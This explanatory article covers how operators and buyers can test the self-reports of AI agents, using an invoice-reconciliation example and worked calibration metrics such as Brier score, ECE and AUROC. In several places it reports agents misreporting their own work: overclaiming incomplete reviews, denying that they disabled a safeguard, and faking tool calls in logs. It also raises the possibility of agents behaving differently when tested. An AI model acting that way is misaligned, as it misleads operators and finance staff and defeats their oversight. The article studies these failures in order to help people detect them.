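# Testing whether an AI agent's reports about itself can be trusted

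## Self-reports by AI agents and the people who rely on them

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task in many steps with little human help. It reads files, runs programs, sends messages or changes records, then continues based on the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and could write to a computer, which excluded chatbots that only converse.

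A self-report is any statement an agent makes about its own abilities, actions, results or likely behaviour. Before a job, an agent may state how likely it is to succeed. Afterwards, it may report what it did, how far it got and whether it followed the rules.

A mid-sized firm might receive about 400 supplier invoices a month and use an agent to reconcile them. For each invoice, the agent looks up the purchase order and the delivery note and compares quantities and prices. If everything matches, it marks the invoice as ready to pay; otherwise it leaves the invoice for an accounts clerk. It has two rules: a manager must approve anything above $10,000, and the agent must never change a supplier's bank details. At the end of the month, the agent writes a summary stating that it checked 400 invoices, matched 376, left 24 for the clerk and followed all the rules. The finance manager reads the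 summary and starts the payment run.

To find out whether that summary is true, the manager needs ground truth, an independent record of what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a booking agent that may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. At the firm, the manager can use the ledger, the accounting system's automatic change history, and a clerk's own comparison of the papers.

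The firm, or operator, runs the agent on real work and can usually see its logs. A buyer is still deciding whether to hire or license an agent and often has only trial access. Neither can normally inspect the computations inside the system, so both depend on black-box tests, which use only the agent's inputs, statements and actions, including logs of those actions.

### The thing under test is a configuration

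An agent is built around a model, the trained network that takes in text and produces text. A model cannot open an invoice by itself. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by supplying tools, memory and instructions. Some writers call this software the scaffold. An "evaluation harness" is the separate equipment that runs a test. Anthropic points out that people who test an agent are testing the harness and the model together.

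A model's score can depend heavily on the harness it runs in. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. At the same effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests compliance with banking conduct rules, which is closer to handling invoices than solving puzzles is. It covers four models and five harnesses, with 156 cases per combination. Averaged over the models, the harnesses hardly differed (87.3% to 92.1% of cases correct). But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it could reach the policy only by searching for it (82.1%).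 Another model showed no harness effect. The statistical test for whether harness effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, so the result is a reason to be wary of testing in a single harness, but a poor basis for ranking models.

Changing an agent's harness does not always change its success rate much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks and found that success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, although the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of 40. But nobody knows in advance whether a different harness will change the result, which is a good reason to follow *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) and name both the model and the harness configuration in any test result.

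Those studies measured success and compliance, not honesty of reporting. The most direct evidence on self-reports comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the same file-review tasks with one instruction changed. Claude models required to delegate work to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) covered more files, but a larger share of their incomplete reviews came with a misleading report.

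An agent's configuration can also change while its name stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to a lower default effort setting, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to be brief. Developers who used the models directly through the programming interface saw no change.

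The invoice firm should therefore record which versions of the model and harness it tested, along with the instructions, tools, permissions, and settings such as effort. If the IT department later replaces the direct lookup of purchase orders with a search box, the old test result becomes weaker evidence about the current agent.

### Four kinds of self-report

A forecast is the agent's stated probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. Before the monthly run, the invoice agent might put the chance of reconciling the whole batch correctly at 90%. An outsider can check forecasts against known outcomes, but only with many forecasts. A single failure after a 90% forecast does not show that the forecast was wrong, because one in ten tasks with that forecast should fail. An agent can give a forecast before, during or after the work, and the wording of the question affects the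 number. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent built on the same model estimate the probability that a piece of code was correct. Its estimates were lower when the prompt told it to look for bugs first.

A completion claim is the agent's statement of what work it has done and how much of it is finished, such as "I compared all 400 invoices with their purchase orders." This is the easiest kind of self-report to check. Anyone with a log of the agent's actions can see whether it opened a given purchase order as soon as the run ends. Without a log, an outsider has to infer the work from its results, for example by planting a wrong price in one invoice and checking whether that invoice is among those left to the clerk.

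Accounts of conduct describe how the agent behaved while doing the task, especially whether it followed its rules. An example is "I sent every invoice above $10,000 for approval and changed no bank details." Such an account can be false even when the work is flawless, and an OpenAI agent has denied disabling a safeguard. Whether anyone can check the account depends on what the surrounding systems record. The accounting system's change history would show whether the agent changed any bank details. But if the agent also read payroll files it should not have opened, and denied it, nobody could check the denial unless a system logged who reads those files.

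The last kind is the prediction of future behaviour, such as "If a supplier sends new bank details by email, I will stop and ask." A tester can check this only by waiting for such an email or sending one, then comparing what the agent does with what it predicted. A forecast is also about the future, but it concerns success at a task, while a prediction of behaviour concerns what the agent would do in some situation, including one where the wrong action would get the job done faster.

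*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' complaints by what the agent had misrepresented and counted 679 cases about its own actions, 213 about the state of the system it was working in, 204 about its tools or abilities and 52 about the sources it cited. In one case, a user learned only later that the agent had not updated one of 15 files, though it had reported doing so. The counts include only misreports that users noticed, so they probably overrepresent the kinds that are easy to check. If an agent wrongly predicts what it would do with a fraudulent email, for example, the user won't find out unless one arrives.

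### Why people take the agent's word

Checking an agent's work can take nearly as long as doing it by hand. Suppose a clerk reconciles 400 invoices a month at six minutes each, which takes 40 hours. Verifying the agent's result on one invoice takes five minutes, because the clerk must open the same three documents and compare the same figures. Checking every invoice therefore takes 33 hours, and most of the saving is lost. Checking only the 24 invoices that the agent left open takes two hours. The clerk saves the other 31 hours by trusting one sentence in the agent's summary, that the remaining 376 invoices matched.

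Comparing the month's total with the suppliers' statements takes only minutes and catches double payments, but it misses a wrong price on an invoice if the supplier's statement has the same wrong price. Anthropic lists human review as the gold standard for quality but also as slow and expensive, and every operator faces roughly that trade-off.

In software work the habit is already well established. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe developers who hand over a task, come back to a report and decide from it what to accept and what to examine. Agents that resume a long job in a later session rely on earlier reports too, so a false statement can pass into new work without any person having read it. (Of the 435 reports they annotated, 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.)

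Forecasts could save review time more selectively. As Kaddour and colleagues note, an operator could automatically accept work when the agent states high confidence and send the rest to a human reviewer. This directs the clerk to the invoices with errors only if the forecasts are good; otherwise, the clerk checks correct invoices while wrong ones get paid.

### Reliability, ability and sincerity

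A more accurate agent can be a less trustworthy reporter of its own work. For example, one agent might handle 95% of 400 invoices correctly but report that all of them are fine, while another handles only 70% correctly but lists the 120 it could not resolve. The clerk can resolve those 120 in 12 hours and then close the month. The first agent leaves only 20 errors, but the clerk would have to spend 33 hours checking all 400 invoices to find them. A firm that can tolerate 20 small errors may still prefer the first agent, but it probably should not if any of the errors could be a $90,000 payment.

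Reports can also be wrong about work that was done well. In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent correctly created four new task files but reported that the number of open tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10. Greater ability does not seem to solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models in two model families and found that, when a review was incomplete, the stronger models were about as likely as the weaker ones to give a misleading account of it. Ability does limit reports in another way, because an agent cannot report a mismatch that it failed to detect.

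Whether a report is sincere is a separate question. Suppose 12 of the 400 invoices were scans that would not open, and the agent still reported 400 comparisons. This may have been a plain error, in which the file reader returned blank pages and the model treated them as read. Training may be responsible. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report admitting partial work may be rated lower in training than one claiming completeness, which would teach a model to make its work look successful. They did not test this, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. There may also have been something that deserves to be called intent, with the agent's output aimed at hiding the gap.

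The finance manager is equally misled whatever the cause, and a test of reliability can count the false report without identifying that cause. Smyth and colleagues counted a final response as overclaiming if it reported work that the agent had not done, according to the agent's own record. They did not infer intent or consider whether the finished product was correct. The cause matters afterwards. A new file reader would fix the blank pages. A trained habit would probably turn up in other tasks as well, and an agent that was hiding the gap might report more carefully whenever it detected a test.

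### What the operator and the buyer can see

The operator's great advantage is being able to read the agent's log. An agent that marked all 400 invoices as matched without opening any would still be right about 376 of them, or 94%. It would look competent from its results, but the operator could see from the log in seconds that it hadn't opened a single invoice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases like this, including agents that reproduced a figure by reading a text file instead of running the program that was supposed to generate it.

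A log can serve as ground truth only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from agents involved in a 2026 hacking incident.

Buyers often get no detailed log of what an agent did. Using public documentation, Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied provided detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who hit a limit. Published test results don't fill this gap, because the developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information on third-party testing for 23.

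| Self-report | Operator's evidence | Buyer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Outcomes of many real jobs, where someone has rechecked them | Outcomes on trial invoices with known answers |
| Completion claim | Action log and ledger | Planted errors; a trace if the vendor provides one |
| Account of conduct | Action log, change history, access records | Final state of the trial system |
| Prediction of behaviour | Every real occasion on which the situation arose | Staged occasions only |

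The operator can also observe the agent for longer. In a year the firm sees 4,800 invoices and perhaps a handful of requests to change bank details. A buyer with a two-week trial sees about 200 invoices and quite possibly no such request, and has to stage one. But the operator knows the right answers only for invoices that a clerk has rechecked, while a buyer who assembles the trial batch knows all of them beforehand.

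The vendor wants the trial to go well and often sets it up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, after a disappointing result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company examined the test harness, turned on two settings that it uses in its own products and saw the score on the public games rise from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company then recommended that people comparing models rely on tests with those settings. This is a fair argument, since a test ought to resemble real use, but a vendor has much more reason to look for faults in the settings after a low score than after a high one. A buyer should at least get written confirmation that the configuration in the trial is the one on sale.

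Even that leaves a gap, because the vendor's tests will not have covered the $10,000 limit or the rule about bank details, which the invoice firm added itself. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on business platforms as a joint product of the platform company, which cannot foresee every use, and the customer, which cannot inspect the model.

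## Scoring stated chances of success

Suppose the invoice firm picks 100 awkward invoices that a clerk has already reconciled, with part deliveries, credit notes or prices in foreign currencies. Before working on each one, the agent states the chance that it will reach the clerk's answer. It says 90% for 50 of the invoices, 70% for 30 and 50% for 20. It then gets 50 of the 100 right.

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
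|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All (mean 76%) | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The stated chances are too high at every level, but they still carry some information, because the agent succeeded more often where it stated a higher chance. Calibration is how closely the stated chances match the frequency of success. Discrimination is how well they separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail. An agent can have either without the other, so a tester needs more than one measure.

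In the formulas below, p is the stated probability for a task, y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, N is the number of tasks, and Σ means "add up".

### The overconfidence gap and calibration error

If an agent is calibrated, about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance will succeed. The quickest check is the overconfidence gap, the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate:

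gap = (1/N) Σ p − (1/N) Σ y

For the invoice agent this is 0.76 − 0.50 = +0.26, or 26 percentage points. A negative gap would mean underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out when the gap is calculated. For example, another agent might say 80% for each of 50 tasks and succeed on 30, then say 60% for each of 50 more and succeed on 40. Its mean forecast and success rate are both 70%, so its gap is zero. Yet its forecasts are off by 20 points at both levels, and it succeeds more often on the tasks where it is less confident.

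Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. The tester sorts the tasks into groups with similar forecasts, called bins, and takes the difference between forecast and success rate in each bin, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of those differences, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − sₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tasks in bin k, fₖ is their mean forecast and sₖ is their success rate. With one bin per stated value, the invoice agent's ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.26. That equals its gap, because its forecasts are too high in every bin. The other agent has a gap of zero and an ECE of 0.20.

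### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 90% forecast adds 0.01 to the sum if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The invoice agent's total is 30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 for the 90% forecasts, 15 × 0.09 + 15 × 0.49 for the 70% forecasts and 20 × 0.25 for the rest. That makes 30.2, which divided by 100 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.302. Taken at face value, the agent's forecasts are worse than saying 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25 without looking at any invoices.

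Some publications reverse the scale. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better. The invoice agent's 0.302 would then become 0.698, which looks like a fairly good score.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Suppose the forecaster believes that a task will succeed with probability q, but states p. The score it should then expect is

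q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) depends only on how uncertain the task is, so the forecaster can change only (p − q)², which reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecast wrong by ε adds ε² to the expected score, whatever the true probability. If the invoice agent believes that it has a 60% chance and says so, it can expect a score of 0.24. If it says 90%, it can expect 0.33, which is worse by 0.3², or 0.09. Small misstatements have little effect on the score, since an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01.

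Some reasonable-looking scores don't reward honest forecasts. If the firm used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, an agent that believed it had a 60% chance of success and forecast p would expect a score of 0.6 − 0.2p. That is lowest at p = 1, so the agent would do best by claiming certainty. Hathidara (2026) lists this score as improper in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* The gap and ECE don't reward honest forecasts either, since an agent that knows its average success rate can score zero on both by giving that number every time.

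A proper scoring rule gives an incentive only to a forecaster that somebody trains or selects by its score. If a buyer scores an ordinary agent afterwards, the rule ensures that exaggeration brings no expected advantage, but it does not make the agent honest. Honest forecasts also get the best score on average, but they do not always have the best chance of winning a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by betting everything on one guess that affects many questions, such as who will win an election. A buyer who tries ten agents and picks the one with the lowest Brier score may therefore get one whose bold forecasts happened to be right.

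### Splitting the Brier score

An agent that said 73% for all 100 tasks and succeeded on half of them would have a Brier score of 0.303, almost the same as the invoice agent's, even though its forecasts would be no help in predicting which tasks will fail. The two cases can be distinguished by breaking the score into its standard components. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this method to Murphy, who published it in 1973.

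The derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out step by step, reuses the algebra above. Within a bin where every forecast is fₖ and the success rate is sₖ, the average score is (fₖ − sₖ)² + sₖ(1 − sₖ). Averaging the last part over all bins gives s(1 − s), where s is the overall success rate, minus the spread of the bins' success rates around s. Writing wₖ for the share of tasks in bin k:

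Brier = Σ wₖ(fₖ − sₖ)² − Σ wₖ(sₖ − s)² + s(1 − s)

The three terms are called, in order, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures how far the stated chances lie from the observed frequencies, so a high value is bad despite the name. Resolution measures how much the success rate differs between the bins, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate and equals the Brier score an agent would get by always stating that rate.

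For the invoice agent, reliability is 0.0695, resolution 0.0175 and uncertainty 0.25, which gives a score of 0.0695 − 0.0175 + 0.25 = 0.302. So the agent loses almost four times as much by exaggerating as it gains by telling tasks apart. Forecasts beat the constant answer only when resolution exceeds reliability. Other proper scores can be split the same way, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to outcomes with more than two values, such as an invoice that may end as "pay", "query" or "reject".

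### AUROC

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but there is a much simpler way to read it. Pick one task that succeeded and one that failed, at random. AUROC is the chance that the successful one had the higher forecast, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻)

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) applies this formula to agents' stated probabilities. In each pair, p⁺ is the forecast for the success and p⁻ is the forecast for the failure. Random forecasts would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every success had a higher forecast than every failure. If all the tasks succeed or all fail, there are no pairs to compare, so the AUROC is undefined.

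The invoice agent's 50 successes and 50 failures make 2,500 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 1,125 pairs, the failure has the higher forecast in 475, and the two forecasts are equal in 900. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,125 + 450) / 2,500 = 0.63, which is slightly better than chance.

How ties are counted matters a lot for agents, because they tend to give round numbers. The formula Rabanser and colleagues print gives ties no credit, so the invoice agent would score 0.45, which looks worse than chance. An agent that said 70% every time would score 0 instead of 0.5. A buyer who reads an AUROC in a vendor's report should ask how the vendor counted ties.

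### Recalibration

An operator with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can correct the forecasts without changing the agent. This method, called recalibration, replaces each stated figure with the frequency of success observed for it. For example, the firm treats the invoice agent's 90% as 60%, its 70% as 50%, and its 50% as 25%.

On the 100 tasks, the replacement brings reliability down to zero and leaves the other two terms as they were. The Brier score falls from 0.302 to 0.25 − 0.0175 = 0.2325, now slightly better than always saying 50%. AUROC stays at 0.63, because 60, 50 and 25 stand in the same order as 90, 70 and 50, and AUROC depends only on order. (If the success rates had run the other way, as with the agent that did better at 60% than at 80%, the replacement would have reversed the order and changed the AUROC as well. Standard recalibration methods forbid such reversals.)

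Even this modest improvement can change a decision. Suppose that accepting a correct result unchecked saves the clerk 5 minutes, while accepting a wrong one loses 20 minutes to repairs. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) gives the general rule. If success brings a reward r and failure a loss c, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds c/(r + c). The threshold here is 20/25, or 80%. A firm that trusted the original forecasts would accept the 50 tasks marked 90%, save 150 minutes on the 30 correct ones and lose 400 on the 20 wrong ones. Recalibration lowers the forecast for those tasks to 60%, which is below the threshold, so the clerk checks them all.

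The new Brier score of 0.2325 is not yet evidence that the correction works, because the firm computed the mapping from the same outcomes it then used for scoring, which guaranteed a reliability of zero. If the agent had given a different forecast for each of 100 tasks, such as 71.3% and 71.4%, replacing each forecast with the observed frequency for its single task would turn it into 0% or 100%. The Brier score would be a perfect 0, but the mapping would be useless for the next invoice.

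The remedy is to test the mapping, unchanged, on new tasks. Suppose the agent does 100 more awkward invoices, again with 50, 30 and 20 at the three levels, and 34, 14 and 7 of them succeed. The raw forecasts score 0.274 and the corrected ones 0.2345. Always stating the new success rate of 55% would score 0.2475. The corrected forecasts did better than both alternatives, so the firm has some reason to keep using the correction, at least until somebody changes the agent's configuration.

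Recalibration is also a way to test other remedies. Asking for bugs first lowered the agents' estimates (section 1), and Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the lower estimates were also better informed. For the OpenAI model they tested, estimates fell by about 11 points on tasks that succeeded and 12 on tasks that failed, so an operator could have got almost the same effect more simply by subtracting a constant. For the Gemini and Claude models, estimates fell more on failed tasks, as they would if the agents had gained real information, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance.

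### Calibrated but useless, and the reverse

Suppose an agent has learned that it succeeds on half of its tasks, so it states a 50% chance of success every time. Its gap and ECE are zero. A finance manager could use this forecast to plan staffing, since about 50 of the next 100 awkward invoices will need a clerk, but could not use it to identify which 50.

Suppose an agent says 99% for each of the 50 tasks it gets right and 95% for each of the 50 it gets wrong. It ranks the tasks perfectly, but 95% is far too high for tasks it gets wrong. The clerk could still use the forecasts without recalibrating them, by checking the lower-ranked half. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when an agent has good discrimination but poor calibration, the order of its forecasts is enough for deciding which results to review, provided that the number of reviews is fixed beforehand. The order isn't enough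 for deciding how many results need a review, or whether a particular payment is safe.

| Forecasts on the 100 tasks | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, as stated | +26 points | 0.26 | 0.302 | 0.63 |
| Invoice agent, recalibrated on the same tasks | 0 | 0 | 0.2325 | 0.63 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 99% on successes, 95% on failures | +47 points | 0.48 | 0.451 | 1 |

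The agent with the perfect ranking has the worst Brier score in the table. It would also gain the most from recalibration, which would turn its forecasts into 100% and 0%.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which judging by calibration alone would favor the wrong forecaster. A hundred cardinals meet to elect one of themselves pope. One forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance, which is perfectly calibrated because one in a hundred is elected. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners, or 20%, is elected, so these forecasts are less well calibrated, though plainly more useful. They do better on the other measures, with a Brier score of 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast and an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.5. However, the supposed miscalibration rests on a single election.

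A good Brier score doesn't prove that an agent is calibrated. An agent might state a 95% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and succeed on 45, then state 30% on each of another 50 and succeed on 5. Its Brier score is 0.111, less than half the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%, but it is overconfident by an average of 12.5 percentage points. As *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes, weighing a probability against costs to make a decision requires the probability itself to be right.

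### Why ECE needs careful handling

ECE depends on how the tester draws the bins. The agent that was 20 points too high at 80% and 20 points too low at 60% has an ECE of 0.20 if each figure has its own bin. With both figures in a single bin from 50% to 100%, its ECE is zero. The invoice agent uses only three figures, so each can have its own bin. If an agent gives figures like 83% or 87%, the tester has to choose the boundaries. Hathidara and *Agentic Self-Awareness* both use ten bins, while the most common choice in earlier research on image classifiers was 15 bins of equal width. Published ECE scores are comparable only if the bins are the same.

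Narrower bins create a different problem. Each bin holds fewer tasks, so chance produces more calibration error. Suppose an agent says 80% for ten tasks and its true chance on each is 80%. It will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and on average its success rate will miss 80% by almost 10 points. ECE ignores the sign of these misses, so misses in opposite directions don't cancel. With 100 tasks in the bin, the average miss is about 3 points. ECE is therefore biased upward in small samples, and the bias is largest for agents whose true calibration error is zero.

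If a perfectly calibrated agent made the same 100 forecasts as the invoice agent, its ECE would average about 0.05 by chance. The invoice agent's ECE of 0.26 is far too large to be due to chance, but an ECE of 0.06 would not have been evidence of miscalibration.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated model. They drew samples of 200 forecasts, sorted them into 15 equal-width bins and repeated this a million times. The expected calibration error (ECE) was systematically well above zero, even though the true error was zero. In another simulation, with fewer than 500 forecasts they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, so a test may need more tasks than that to detect smaller errors.

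*V-ECE* (2026) attributes the bias to using the same data both to estimate the success rate in each bin and to measure the distance from it. Testing a recalibration on the tasks that produced it is another form of the same mistake, and the two can combine. Kaddour and colleagues report that a standard recalibration curve reduced the OpenAI model's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. With about 100 tasks, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average an ECE of roughly 0.04 with all its forecasts in a single bin. An operator would therefore probably see an ECE above 0.01 on new tasks, although the improvement over 0.30 is too large to be an artefact of reusing data.

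Using few bins reduces the bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible as the sample grows, if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. Roelofs and colleagues also found less bias when each bin held the same number of forecasts than when each covered the same width, because forecasts by agents and models tend to cluster at the top of the scale, leaving the lower equal-width bins nearly empty. A firm with 100 tasks and an agent that tends to give round numbers would probably do best to publish the table of stated figures and success rates next to the ECE, so that readers can see how many tasks each difference is based on.

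### Comparing scores from different tasks

Brier scores from task sets of different difficulty are not directly comparable. On routine invoices, where an agent succeeds 95% of the time, always saying 95% scores 0.0475 but gives no information about individual invoices. The recalibrated invoice agent scores 0.2325, a higher and therefore worse figure, on the awkward ones. Hoessly found the same in simulations with medical data. Osteoporosis forecasts that were all 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect forecasts of who smokes had 0.168, because only 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked.

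Even if two sets of tasks both have a 50% success rate, their best possible scores can differ. Perfect forecasts score about 0.25 if every task is a coin toss, but 0 if half the tasks are certain to succeed and the other half are certain to fail. So a score close to the uncertainty term may mean that the agent is a poor forecaster, or that nobody could have foreseen the outcomes.

Election and weather forecasters can be compared on the same events, but when agents forecast their own success, the outcomes depend on the agent. Given identical invoices, an agent that gets 95% right will usually have a lower Brier score than one that gets 50% right, even if it is worse at predicting which invoices it will get wrong. To separate self-knowledge from ability, Barkan and colleagues reweighted the tasks for each model so that all the models had the same success rate. A simpler approach is to compare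 each agent's score with its own uncertainty term. The score can also be adjusted for each task's estimated difficulty, though a firm testing one agent on its own invoices will rarely have good difficulty estimates. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench, a public ranking of AI forecasters, used a difficulty-adjusted score as its official metric until March 2026 and then moved to a rescaled version.

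Mixing easy and hard tasks in one test can also give the less useful agent the better score. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. The same arithmetic applies to 50 awkward invoices with a 50% success rate and 50 routine ones with a 95% success rate. An agent that foresaw every failure among the routine invoices, but knew nothing about the awkward ones, would score 0.125. One that knew nothing about the routine invoices, but improved its score on the awkward ones from 0.25 to 0.15, would get about 0.10 and look better. The firm might well prefer the first agent, because no clerk would otherwise open the routine invoices, so it should score the two groups separately.

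AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test. If half the test consists of clean one-page invoices and half of barely legible scans, the agent can get a high AUROC just by telling the two apart, and so could a rule based on scan quality. Hathidara therefore also compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which controls for task difficulty. This check is useful because, in that study, a predictor that knew only how far an attempt had gone and how much text the agent had written reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86.

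All these measures assume the answer key is right. Suppose an agent's true chance of success is 90% on every task and it says so, but the clerk's record is wrong for 5% of the invoices. The agent will then appear to succeed only 86% of the time and look 4 points overconfident, and it would get a better expected score by saying 86%. Rabanser and colleagues found a much worse case in a customer-service test, where 24 of the 50 airline tasks had faulty answers or ambiguous instructions. When they dropped those 24 tasks, the measured calibration improved markedly for many of the agents, even though the agents themselves had not changed.

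## How well agents forecast their own success

In most published tests, AI agents overestimate their chances of success by tens of percentage points. Their ability to pick out the tasks they will fail varies much more, from no better than chance to quite good, depending on the kind of work and on when and how they are asked.

### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming tasks from the history of real software projects. A typical task requires changing about 107 lines across four files, and the agent succeeds if its code passes tests the agent can't see. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the 100 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

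A separate instance of the same model, not the agent that did the work, made the forecasts. It could read the project's files and history but could not run or change any code. Before the work it saw only the task and the project, during the work it saw what the agent had done so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. At the invoice firm, this would be like asking a second copy of the agent whether the first had reconciled an invoice correctly. Because the second copy lacks whatever the first learned by running the code, its forecast is closer to a colleague's review than to a strict self-report.

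The table gives the mean forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
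| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

The forecasts tended to be overconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for tasks the agent failed gave it a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the forecasts for tasks it succeeded at gave it less than a 30% chance.

The AUROCs are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it is 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues report seven intervals, and only the one for Claude's bug-hunting forecasts (0.51 to 0.76) is entirely above chance.

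All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though they had less information. None of the differences is individually significant, and if timing made no difference, all three models would still do better beforehand about one time in eight. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the exact name of the setting in the underlying Chromium software. The reviewer later gave the finished code an 82% chance of success, but it failed.

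During the work, Claude's mean forecast of success fell to 17%, below its real success rate, then rose to 61% once the work was finished. The drop was hardly informative, because it was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. The wording of the question, rather than its timing, may have caused the drop. The question during the work asked the reviewer to consider signs of confusion, while the ordinary question afterwards asked only whether the code was correct. Because the timing and wording changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

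### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

The last two rows of the table differ only in the wording of the prompt, and asking for bugs lowered the overconfidence gap by 12 to 15 points for every model. In one task, the agent tried to make a library catalogue return a new identifier, but its code failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave it 25%. Asking for bugs also raised the cost of a forecast from $0.23 to $0.52.

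For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, simple recalibration did better than the prompt. The prompt worked like subtracting a constant (section 2) and left the forecasts 26 points too high, whereas recalibration can remove the whole excess. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt lowered forecasts by 18 and 16 points on failures but only 5 and 8 on successes. If that difference is more than chance, recalibration alone can't reproduce it, because it changes equal forecasts by the same amount, even when only one of the tasks contains a bug.

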